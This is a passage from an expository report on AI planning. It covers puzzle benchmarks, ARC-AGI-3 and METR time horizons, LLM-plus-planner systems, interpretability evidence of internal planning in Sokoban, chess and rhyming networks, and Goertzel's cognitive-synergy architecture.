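Later tests confirmed parts of both sides' arguments. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer was long. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that its 30,000-token limit cut off no answers, and likewise concluded that output length was not the main problem in Tower of Hanoi.

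On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. It also had little trouble with boats for two, although the models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs in a boat that size. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how much planning it takes, since a boat for four can move any number of pairs by repeating the same simple pattern.

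Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a known method without error. *LEAD* (2026) uses it this way, giving models the best strategy and recording whether they choose the wrong move or misstate the resulting position. Only months after Apple's results, Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, so the collapse point is not a fixed limit. Apple's results showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences, but not that such models cannot plan.

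### Games whose rules the player has to discover

The prompts in all these tests state the rules, but ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, states none of them. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a player has to find out what the actions do, which object it controls, and what counts as winning. *Schema* (2026) describes the games as grids of 64 by 64 cells, with later levels that combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games and 110 that the foundation doesn't release for general use. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities the games require.

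The scoring rewards players for learning quickly. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, every action counts, whether the player is exploring or carrying out a plan. The score for a completed level is

(human baseline ÷ player's number of actions)²

with a maximum of 115%, where the baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline is 30 actions, a program that takes 60 scores 25% on that level, and one that takes 300 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels that the program doesn't finish earn nothing. A very low score can therefore mean that a program finished few levels, or that it finished many of them by clumsy trial and error.

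When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that shows a model each screen and passes its chosen action back to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that this second harness preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next, and that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels.

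Both scores belong to the same model, so the gap of 37 points comes from the software around it. The most likely explanation is memory. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after each move has to work out again what the objects do and what it was trying to achieve. With its reasoning preserved, Astra could build on what it had already learned. If so, most of its remaining failures on the standard harness happened because it lost track of its discoveries, rather than because it couldn't make them or plan with them.

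The squared score may also make the gap look larger than it is. If Astra had completed every level on the standard harness, a score of 62.7% would correspond to only about 26% more actions than the baseline. The standard harness is the same for all companies' models, so it gives the fairer comparison between them. The higher figure shows what Astra can do with a memory system designed for it, which is closer to how customers use the model.

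How much of this is planning is debatable. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. A model that receives the screen as thousands of numbers must first recognise that some of them form a wall or a key. If that is the main difficulty, scores have risen partly because models perceive the games better. Still, a program can hardly match people's action counts on unfamiliar puzzles without an effective way to choose its next action. Whether a near-perfect score amounts to general intelligence is a separate dispute, and the foundation warns against concluding that it does.

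### How long a task can a model complete?

Most work is less neatly defined than a puzzle. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress on longer practical tasks, most of them in software. It times skilled people on each task and runs AI models on the same ones. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

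METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also said its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

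A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person two working days, so the figure doesn't mean it can replace someone for that long. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, the model would complete all of them only about 3% of the time without retries. Human time is also a rough measure of planning. A task can take a person all day because it involves a lot of reading or typing, which a model does quickly. Unlike a test of a single written plan, though, the measure does show that models can keep a long piece of work on course and correct mistakes as they go.

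### Letting a program check the plan

Kambhampati proposes not relying on language models alone for planning, because their plans are unreliable. He and his colleagues divide planning into two parts, knowing which actions exist and what they do, and arranging those actions so that none undoes or blocks another. Language models have broad knowledge for the first part, and symbolic planners are dependable at the second. AlphaGeometry divides its work in a similar way.

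In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes and external programs criticise:

1. The language model writes a complete plan.
2. A checker such as VAL tests it and finds, for example, that step 3 picks up a block with something on top of it.
3. The system adds this error to the prompt and asks for a new plan.
4. The process repeats until a plan passes or the system runs out of attempts.

Valmeekam and colleagues report that this approach solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics problems, while GPT-4 on its own had solved about 34% and 14% in the 2023 tests. Its main advantage is that it never outputs a plan that breaks the checker's rules. It may still fail to find a plan, because the checker can't supply one.

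A planner can also repair the model's draft. In the 2023 experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-written plans to LPG, a planner that starts with a flawed plan and removes the flaws one by one. LPG needed fewer search steps than when it started with an empty or random plan, so a wrong plan can still be useful if much of it is right.

A related method leaves all the planning to the symbolic planner and uses the language model to translate an ordinary request into PDDL. Translation suits language models, and the planner is fast, exact and needs little compute. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that some can write missing actions for a PDDL description or help turn a request into a formal problem.

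The weak point is the translation. The planner's guarantee covers only the problem as the model wrote it down. Suppose that, in the three-block problem, the model correctly writes that C is on A but also lists A as having nothing on it. The planner then finds a shorter plan than before:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

Every step satisfies the written preconditions, so VAL would accept the plan if given the same description. In the real world, A is at the bottom of a tower of three blocks when the hand has to lift it. This is model exploitation again, with a faulty description instead of a faulty neural network. A planner that searches for short plans is especially likely to exploit a missing rule, because breaking a rule often saves steps.

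Some mistakes are easier to catch than others. If the model misplaces a bracket or uses an action it never defined, the planner rejects the file. But the file is still valid if it is missing a precondition or an effect, or if the goal leaves out part of what the user wanted. To find those mistakes, someone has to compare the description with the real situation, or try the plan and see where it fails.

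LLM-Modulo's checkers also need a correct description. Both methods therefore work best where the rules are stable and people can write them down once, as in a warehouse or a timetable. In a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, the player would have to discover the rules before writing them down. Without a formal description, an agent can still rely on predictions in words, as Deng and colleagues' system does for web research. It can compare those predictions with what happens and make a new plan when they differ, but it finds the mistake only after it has acted.

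## Do neural networks plan internally without a planner?

MuZero plans with a separate search program, and a reasoning language model writes out its plans as text. A network could also plan in its internal activity, before it outputs a move or a word. If ordinary training produces this kind of planning, designers wouldn't have to build a planner, and the case for new planning algorithms would be weaker.

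Strong chess play alone can't show whether a network plans. The transformer that reached a grandmaster-level rating without search may look ahead internally, or it may combine thousands of rules of thumb for choosing good moves.

### How to look for a hidden plan

Researchers use three kinds of evidence, and the simplest is behaviour. If a network plays better when it gets extra time before its first move, it must be doing something useful with that time, and planning is a natural explanation.

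A probe is a small program, usually a linear formula, that learns to predict something from the network's internal activity, such as where a game character will go ten moves from now. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains this information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a policy for the four rooms in a row always goes right. A probe that detects which room the agent is in can predict all its future moves, even though the policy only repeats one action. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) make the same point in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* with a language model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

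Interventions test whether the network uses the information. Researchers alter its internal activity to represent a different plan, then let the network continue. If it carries out the new plan, the altered activity helped cause its behaviour. Any large disturbance can change what a network does, so careful experiments also make random changes of the same size for comparison.

### A network that solves Sokoban

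In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning, with no planner and no world model. The network has three layers, each arranged as a grid that matches the board, and runs them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries its internal activity from one move to the next.

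Guez and colleagues trained a network for a billion steps, after which it solved 99% of levels it had never seen. In the same test, a network whose design includes simulated rollouts solved 84%, and one built to imitate a planner's sweeps through the four rooms solved 56%. When the researchers made their trained network stand still for a few steps at the start, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. They proposed judging whether a network plans by such behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it, but later researchers wanted to see the plans themselves.

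In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) attached probes to every square of a network of this design. One probe predicted which direction the player would next enter the square from, and another predicted which direction the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, usually with a few flaws. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. When the network had to stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate although nothing on the board had changed.

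Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They altered its activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the player or the box towards the long one. When they made these changes in the network's last layer, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes. For boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

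At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a stricter test on difficult levels from the standard collection. Their probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They then altered what each probe read and counted how often the network's behaviour changed to match. The prediction score in this table has a maximum of 100 and penalises both missed and false predictions:

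| What the probe reads | Prediction score | Interventions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The interventions suggest that the network mainly plans where the boxes will go, although prediction alone would suggest that it plans the player's movements nearly as well. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted as a success any change of direction that didn't immediately trap the box. Bush and colleagues redirected the player far more successfully, but they used simple levels and altered a whole route at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues altered only one square at a time.

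The network also often walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward slightly. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, and about 75% of these early circles disappeared when the researchers made the network wait for six steps first. The plan that the probes decoded also improved faster during circles than at other times. Training had therefore taught the network to take more time to plan when needed.

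It is less clear whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, but they have low confidence in this conclusion. Bush and colleagues think the process closely resembles a search that works from both ends at once.

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains the mechanism. It found that particular parts of the network's memory store future moves. The connections between them encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. These connections extend a route square by square from the boxes and from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few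 steps. This is a form of backtracking that nobody programmed, and it lets another route grow in place of the erased steps.

The designers still helped by matching the grid inside the network to the grid of the game. A recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of the levels. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long but simple zigzag corridors. It solved every board up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it ran. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man, but they say that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

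### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 before it moves the knight.

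This version of Leela processes the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, so researchers can examine its activity square by square. Jenner and colleagues changed each puzzle slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activity on one square with the activity from the changed puzzle.

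In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, replacing the activity on the destination square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The other squares had less effect, apart from the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two versions. Replacing the activity on the most influential of these other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

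The team also found a component that often passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

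Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly with the position. Jenner and colleagues also chose difficult puzzles, which favoured look-ahead. Many involved a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that didn't.

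Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban network that planning can arise without a planner. Leela learned by imitating the results of tree searches by an earlier version of itself, so a planner produced its training data. The Sokoban network learned only from rewards.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model that writes a rhyming couplet has to end the second line on a rhyme and make sense on the way there. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. Before it began the second line, its internal activity already contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". (A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for a concept.)

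When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In several examples, the whole line changed to fit its new ending. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

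Tests of other models in 2026 found much less planning. For Hanna and Ameisen, an internal plan must both cause the planned word to appear, which they call forward planning, and shape the words before it, which they call backward planning. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the coming word "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made successful models choose "an" less often, and amplifying them helped models that had failed.

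This is planning one word ahead. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen altered the models' activity at the end of the first line to call for a different rhyme, and the larger models produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so there was little backward planning. These models mostly start the second line without preparing its ending, then use the first line to find the rhyming sound as the end approaches.

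In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested larger models from three families. In the largest of each, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the output switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it almost never did, because these models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

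The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the plausible range is 48% to 78%. The test also checked only whether the line ended with the right sound, so Gemma may have moved the required sound to the line break without choosing a word, which would be less of a plan than Claude's "rabbit". *What's the plan?*, a study presented in 2026, reports that similar interventions can change a rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. Like Ma and Rui's test, these results show that internal activity controls a later word, which is easier to establish than backward planning.

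Hanna and Ameisen suggest why ordinary training produces so little planning of this kind. During pretraining, if the model would have chosen "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an", so it never has to cope with its own mistake. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, where it has to continue from any bad start, so reasoning models may have more to gain from planning ahead. This is still a hypothesis, and the models in these experiments are much smaller than today's leading ones.

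### The board and the map

Networks sometimes also learn the world model that a planner would need, without being explicitly trained to. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "world model" for different things, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. Two well-known experiments show how much the evidence for a world model can depend on the network and the test.

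Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2022, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was empty, black or white. When the researchers altered this internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Ma and Rui note that a follow-up by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that even linear probes can read and change the representation.

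In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that its directions implied, they found streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets reduced the network's success rate from nearly 100% to about 67%.

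Both networks did their normal task almost perfectly, so good performance doesn't guarantee a coherent model. The training data seems to explain part of the difference between their models. The best-known version of Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, which lead to a wide range of positions, while taxi trips mostly follow sensible routes. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random walks through the city formed a better map.

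Neither experiment tested planning. Othello-GPT represents the current board, but it learned only which moves are legal and never tried to win.

### Does general competence require a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. Such an agent can't work the way the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could just react to what it senses.

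The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same over time. The agent receives goals of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, and sometimes a choice between alternative goals. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often.

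A sticky door illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose an observer can't look inside the agent but can give it goals and see which it pursues. The observer lets the agent choose between opening the door more than 60 times in 100 tries and opening it at most 60 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it chooses "more than 60", but chooses "at most 70" when the threshold is 70, the door probably opens on between 60% and 70% of tries. By repeating this test for every action and outcome, the observer can build a model of the agent's environment from its choices.

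If an outcome's true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome that occurs half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 with 11 sub-goals, 0.11 with 51 and 0.02 with 1,001. An agent that can complete long sequences must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often. But the model can leave out rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit with 51 sub-goals is about 0.02, so an agent could meet the conditions without learning that the outcome ever happens.

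The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about agents that can handle only one sub-goal at a time. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent need not have a model if its goals concern only the next state. The network with the incoherent map of Manhattan doesn't contradict the theorem, because it had learned to make trips with one destination each and failed when conditions changed.

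The theorem implies that designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model by choosing a model-free method, since a general agent will need a model anyway. But they don't necessarily have to build the model as a separate part, because any training that produces such an agent will also produce one.

### Having a model and planning well

A person who has just learned the rules of chess has a perfect model of the game and still plays badly. To plan well, an agent also has to use its model to examine the right possibilities, judge where they lead, and act on the result. The theorem shows only that an outsider could work out a model from the agent's choices. The agent may never use that model to simulate anything, because its choices could come from a policy that training has already adapted to all those goals.

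A network can also look ahead and then not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela "forgets" and argues that learned priors (general expectations about which moves are good) override the network's look-ahead. If that is right, better look-ahead in such a network wouldn't always lead to better moves.

A network that plans internally also has a fixed amount of computation per move, unless it can learn to delay, as the Sokoban network did. A separate search program can run for as long as its user allows. A larger version of Guez and colleagues' network solved 80% of the hardest Sokoban levels in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a much smaller network solved 94% in 10 hours.

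## Could existing algorithms be enough if they were integrated better?

Adding a search program to a trained network usually makes it stronger, as it has in chess, Go and Sokoban. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), expects much larger gains from combining many kinds of algorithm. In 2012, he gave three reasons why nobody had built an AGI: weak hardware, low funding and an "integration bottleneck", the difficulty of getting complex components to work as one system. In 2018, he wrote that AGI needs no "radically different algorithms", only better use of the ones we have.

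### The argument for integration

*CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) describes a design intended to overcome the bottleneck. The theorist Marcus Hutter has shown that a very simple program could reach any level of general intelligence if efficiency didn't matter, so Goertzel sees the real problem as achieving intelligence with the limited computing power of an actual machine. He argues that no algorithm yet discovered can do this by itself, because each suits one kind of knowledge and eventually meets a combinatorial explosion, where the number of possibilities grows too fast to search.

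An algorithm that writes programs by choosing one of 20 instructions at each of 10 places has about 10 trillion programs to consider. If another component can identify 5 instructions as the only ones that matter for the task, fewer than 10 million remain. This reduction is useful only if the solution needs no other instructions, so the second component must have information that the first lacks.

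Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" for different algorithms helping one another past the points where each would get stuck alone. AlphaGeometry is a small example, since its language model helps when its deduction engine gets stuck.

Goertzel argued that earlier combinations of algorithms hadn't produced AGI because researchers had combined them in the wrong way. Separate research communities had developed the algorithms from different principles and tuned them for different tasks, whereas the parts of the brain evolved together. He called close integration, rather than any particular algorithm, the "secret sauce" that could produce human-level AGI from the technology of the time. He didn't claim that his design was the only route or that it copied the brain.

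### One graph for every component

CogPrime assigns each kind of knowledge to a different algorithm:

| Component | Kind of knowledge | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) | Facts and relationships | Draws conclusions from uncertain premises |
| MOSES | Procedures | Evolves programs by varying and combining the best ones so far |
| Simulation engine | Past and imagined events | Plays events out in an internal world |
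| DeSTIN | Sights and movements | Finds patterns at several scales with a deep learning network |
| ECAN | What deserves attention | Spreads importance between related items |

These components all work on one large graph, the Atomspace. Its nodes can stand for objects, concepts or procedures, and its links for relationships such as "cats eat mice". A link can join more than two nodes or point to another link, so the graph can also store statements about statements. Goertzel calls both nodes and links "Atoms".

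Each Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value consists of a strength, which is a probability, and a weight of evidence. A robot that has seen one of two towers fall and a robot that has seen 100 of 200 fall would both give "towers fall" a strength of 0.5, but the second would give it a much higher weight of evidence. The attention value records how important the Atom is now and how important it is likely to be in the long run.

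The graph stores a concept as both a "key" and a "map". The key for "tower" might hold a few core facts, the best-known examples and the main steps in building one. The map is a much larger web of weak associations with other images, events and procedures. Activating either one usually activates the other. Logic works best on the key, and attention spreads through the map somewhat as activity spreads through a neural network.

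CogPrime is a design for a mind, and OpenCog is the software for building it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a nearly complete rewrite of that software, undertaken because the old version scaled poorly and was hard to use. Two developers had connected the old version to Torch, a deep learning library, but the combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural network software.

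Hyperon adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the graph. The rule "if x is human, then x is mortal" is an entry that a program can look up, apply to Socrates, or rewrite. The logic component can therefore, in principle, reason about the contents of a procedure that the evolutionary component has just written, whereas it could only run an ordinary Python program. *OpenCog Hyperon* presents CogPrime as the historical default design for the new software, though developers can also use the software to explore other designs.

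### A robot builds a tower

One of Goertzel's examples is a preschool robot whose goal is to please its teacher. Suppose the teacher asks for a tower as tall as a chair. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the components could divide the work.

The perception network adds the blocks it detects to the graph. ECAN assigns high importance to the teacher's request, and this importance spreads to "tower", "block" and the robot's memories of building. PLN then searches for a procedure likely to achieve the goal in the present context. Working backwards from the goal, it finds that piling up blocks produces a tall tower 90% of the time. The teacher is pleased 80% of the time when there is a tall tower and 20% of the time otherwise. If her reaction depends only on the result, piling up blocks has a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of pleasing her.

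This is decision-time planning. The robot can also run the procedure in its simulation engine, where the tower reaches chair height in only 30% of trials because the robot has never built one so tall, and the chance of pleasing the teacher falls to 38%.

PLN now searches for a better procedure by listing the combinations of rules and stored facts that might lead to one. It estimates each combination's chance of success from similar past inferences and works further backward from the promising ones. If none looks promising, Goertzel's design treats the inference as stuck and calls another process, which here could be MOSES. MOSES starts with the piling program, makes variations, tests them in the simulation engine and combines the best. One variation builds a wide base first and succeeds in 85% of trials, which brings the chance of pleasing the teacher to 71%.

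PLN can also help MOSES. If MOSES has too many variations to search, PLN can infer that balls roll away and exclude every program that uses a ball as a base. After the robot builds the real tower, it updates the truth values, and ECAN gives the successful method more attention next time.

Cooperation doesn't eliminate model exploitation. If the simulation overestimates friction, MOSES may evolve a tower that stands only in the simulation, though comparing the simulation with the robot's memories could at least reveal the error.

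### When cooperation helps

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines these ideas more exactly. A process is stuck if it can find no step that would, with high probability and confidence, bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck.

Suppose logic and evolutionary learning each get stuck in 40% of situations:

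| How their failures overlap | Exactly one is stuck | Both are stuck |
|---|---|---|
| They fail in the same situations | 0% | 40% |
| Their failures are independent | 48% | 16% |
| They never fail together | 80% | 0% |

Adding a second algorithm brings no benefit in the first row and could in principle remove every failure in the last. But the measure counts only the cases where one algorithm could help when the other fails. To help in practice, the working algorithm must also be able to interpret the other's problem and return an answer the other can use.

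Goertzel expresses this as a comparison of how much computation each route takes. Suppose logic would take 100 units of computation to get from "Bob is nice" to "Bob is helpful". Translating the problem into a form that evolutionary learning can use takes 10 units, solving it there takes 30, and translating the answer back takes 10. The total is 50, so switching to evolutionary learning is worthwhile. If each translation took 40 units, the total would be 110, and it would be better to continue with logic alone.

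Goertzel conjectures that the best algorithms to combine are similar enough to translate partial results between them with little computation, but different enough to fail in different places. PLN, MOSES and pattern mining, which searches the graph for frequent patterns, may meet this condition because all three extend a pattern in the graph step by step. When one can't find a useful extension, the others can start from the same partial result. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds that specialised algorithms must have access to one another's internal states. Most systems that pair a language model with a symbolic planner are less closely connected, because the model and planner exchange only finished plans and error messages.

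### Soar

The idea of a system that gets unstuck by thinking in a different way is older than CogPrime. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar, one of the best-known integrated architectures, in the early 1980s. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), in the basic cycle of Soar and the similar ACT-R, long-term procedural memory tests the contents of working memory and selects a single deliberate act that changes them.

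When Soar's rules don't determine its next action, the system reaches an impasse. It then sets a subgoal of resolving the impasse, for example by trying out the options in an internal model. A mechanism called chunking turns the result into a new rule, so Soar can respond immediately the next time. AlphaZero also learns to reproduce the results of its planning quickly, but it does this by adjusting a network rather than storing explicit rules.

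Early Soar had one form of long-term memory and one learning mechanism, and its designers hoped that these would be enough. CogPrime began with the opposite assumption, Goertzel's view that different kinds of knowledge need different treatment. Soar's designers later added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and events, which supports his view. But Soar's parts communicate mainly through working memory, whereas CogPrime's algorithms are supposed to continue from one another's partial results.

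*From Mimicry to True Intelligence* finds a similar limit in ACT-R, whose specialised modules communicate through narrow channels. It lists deep, multidirectional transfer between specialised modules as an open problem for AGI. Cognitive synergy is a proposed solution to that problem, so Goertzel can't cite existing architectures as proof that it works. Integrated architectures can still be useful. In the 1990s, Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in US military exercises. But four decades of development have not made Soar generally intelligent, and people still write much of the knowledge it uses.

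### The turn to predictive coding

Goertzel has recently put more emphasis on the algorithms themselves. In Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he calls the industry's concentration on variations of GPT "a waste of resources" because the resulting models all do roughly the same thing. According to the article, he thinks scale isn't enough without the right algorithms. His main complaint is that transformers can't keep updating their weights to learn from new experience.

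Ben Goertzel still believes in integration. In Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*, he describes Hyperon as a combination of neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, and gives 2027–28 as his best guess for human-level AGI. But in AGI Society's *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference* (2026), he says that scaling language models won't achieve this and that "research advances are still required".

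Continual learning is a problem for Hyperon too. Its graph can store a new fact immediately, but a neural network inside the system, like any other, has difficulty adding new knowledge if it learns only in a separate training phase. Goertzel has therefore worked on active predictive coding as another way to train networks.

Backpropagation, the standard method, compares the network's output with the desired output and carries the error backwards through every layer to work out how to change each weight. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network first adjusts its activity to reduce all the prediction errors together. Each weight then changes according to the error right next to it.

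Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, joined by two weights of 1. The input is 1, so the output is 1, but the correct output is 2. Predictive coding holds the output at 2 and lets the hidden unit settle. The first weight predicts a hidden activity of 1, while the output would fit best if that activity were 2. The unit settles halfway, at 1.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 on each side. Each weight then changes by

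step size × local error × activity feeding into the weight

With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and the second by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.075. The next time the network receives the input, its output is 1.05 × 1.075, or about 1.13, which is closer to 2. No error signal had to travel back through the whole network after the activity settled. The "active" version also chooses actions, so the network learns from their results.

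Goertzel's *ActPC-Geom* (2025) aims to speed up this method with information geometry, which measures distances between probability distributions and can help choose better weight changes. According to its subtitle, the goal is "scalable online neural-symbolic learning", where "online" means learning as data arrives. His related *ActPC-Chem* (2024) applies a discrete version of the method to an "algorithmic chemistry", a population of small programs that transform one another. He proposes ActPC-Chem as a possible core for Hyperon.

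Local updates make it easier to learn while acting, but they don't prevent new learning from overwriting old learning. In the example, the update improved the network's response to one input, but the same change could worsen its response to another. Predictive coding therefore addresses only one part of continual learning.

Whether this still counts as using existing algorithms depends on whether the idea or the algorithm has to be new. Predictive coding is not a recent idea, and *ActPC-Geom* cites Karl Friston's 2009 account of the brain as a system that minimises a measure closely related to prediction error. But replacing backpropagation changes the learning rule, and a version that could train large networks efficiently would be a new algorithm in the narrowest sense. In 2018 Goertzel ruled out only "radically different" algorithms, so he hasn't clearly contradicted himself. His claim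 has still become weaker, because if Hyperon needs active predictive coding to succeed, better integration of the algorithms available in 2012 or 2018 was not enough.

### What OpenCog and Hyperon have demonstrated

The evidence for this approach consists mostly of design arguments, prototypes and small applications. Novamente, the system OpenCog grew out of, produced research papers and what Goertzel calls limited practical deployments, especially in language processing and signal analysis. *Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel et al., 2011) applied the OpenCog design to controlling virtual agents and robots, but presented cognitive synergy as a hypothesis.

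Developers have also tested MeTTa as a language. Goertzel and colleagues describe a very short MeTTa program by Jonathan Warrell for a form of set theory in which a set can contain itself. The program shows that MeTTa can express unusual structures concisely, which may help researchers build components, but it isn't evidence that the components make one another more intelligent.

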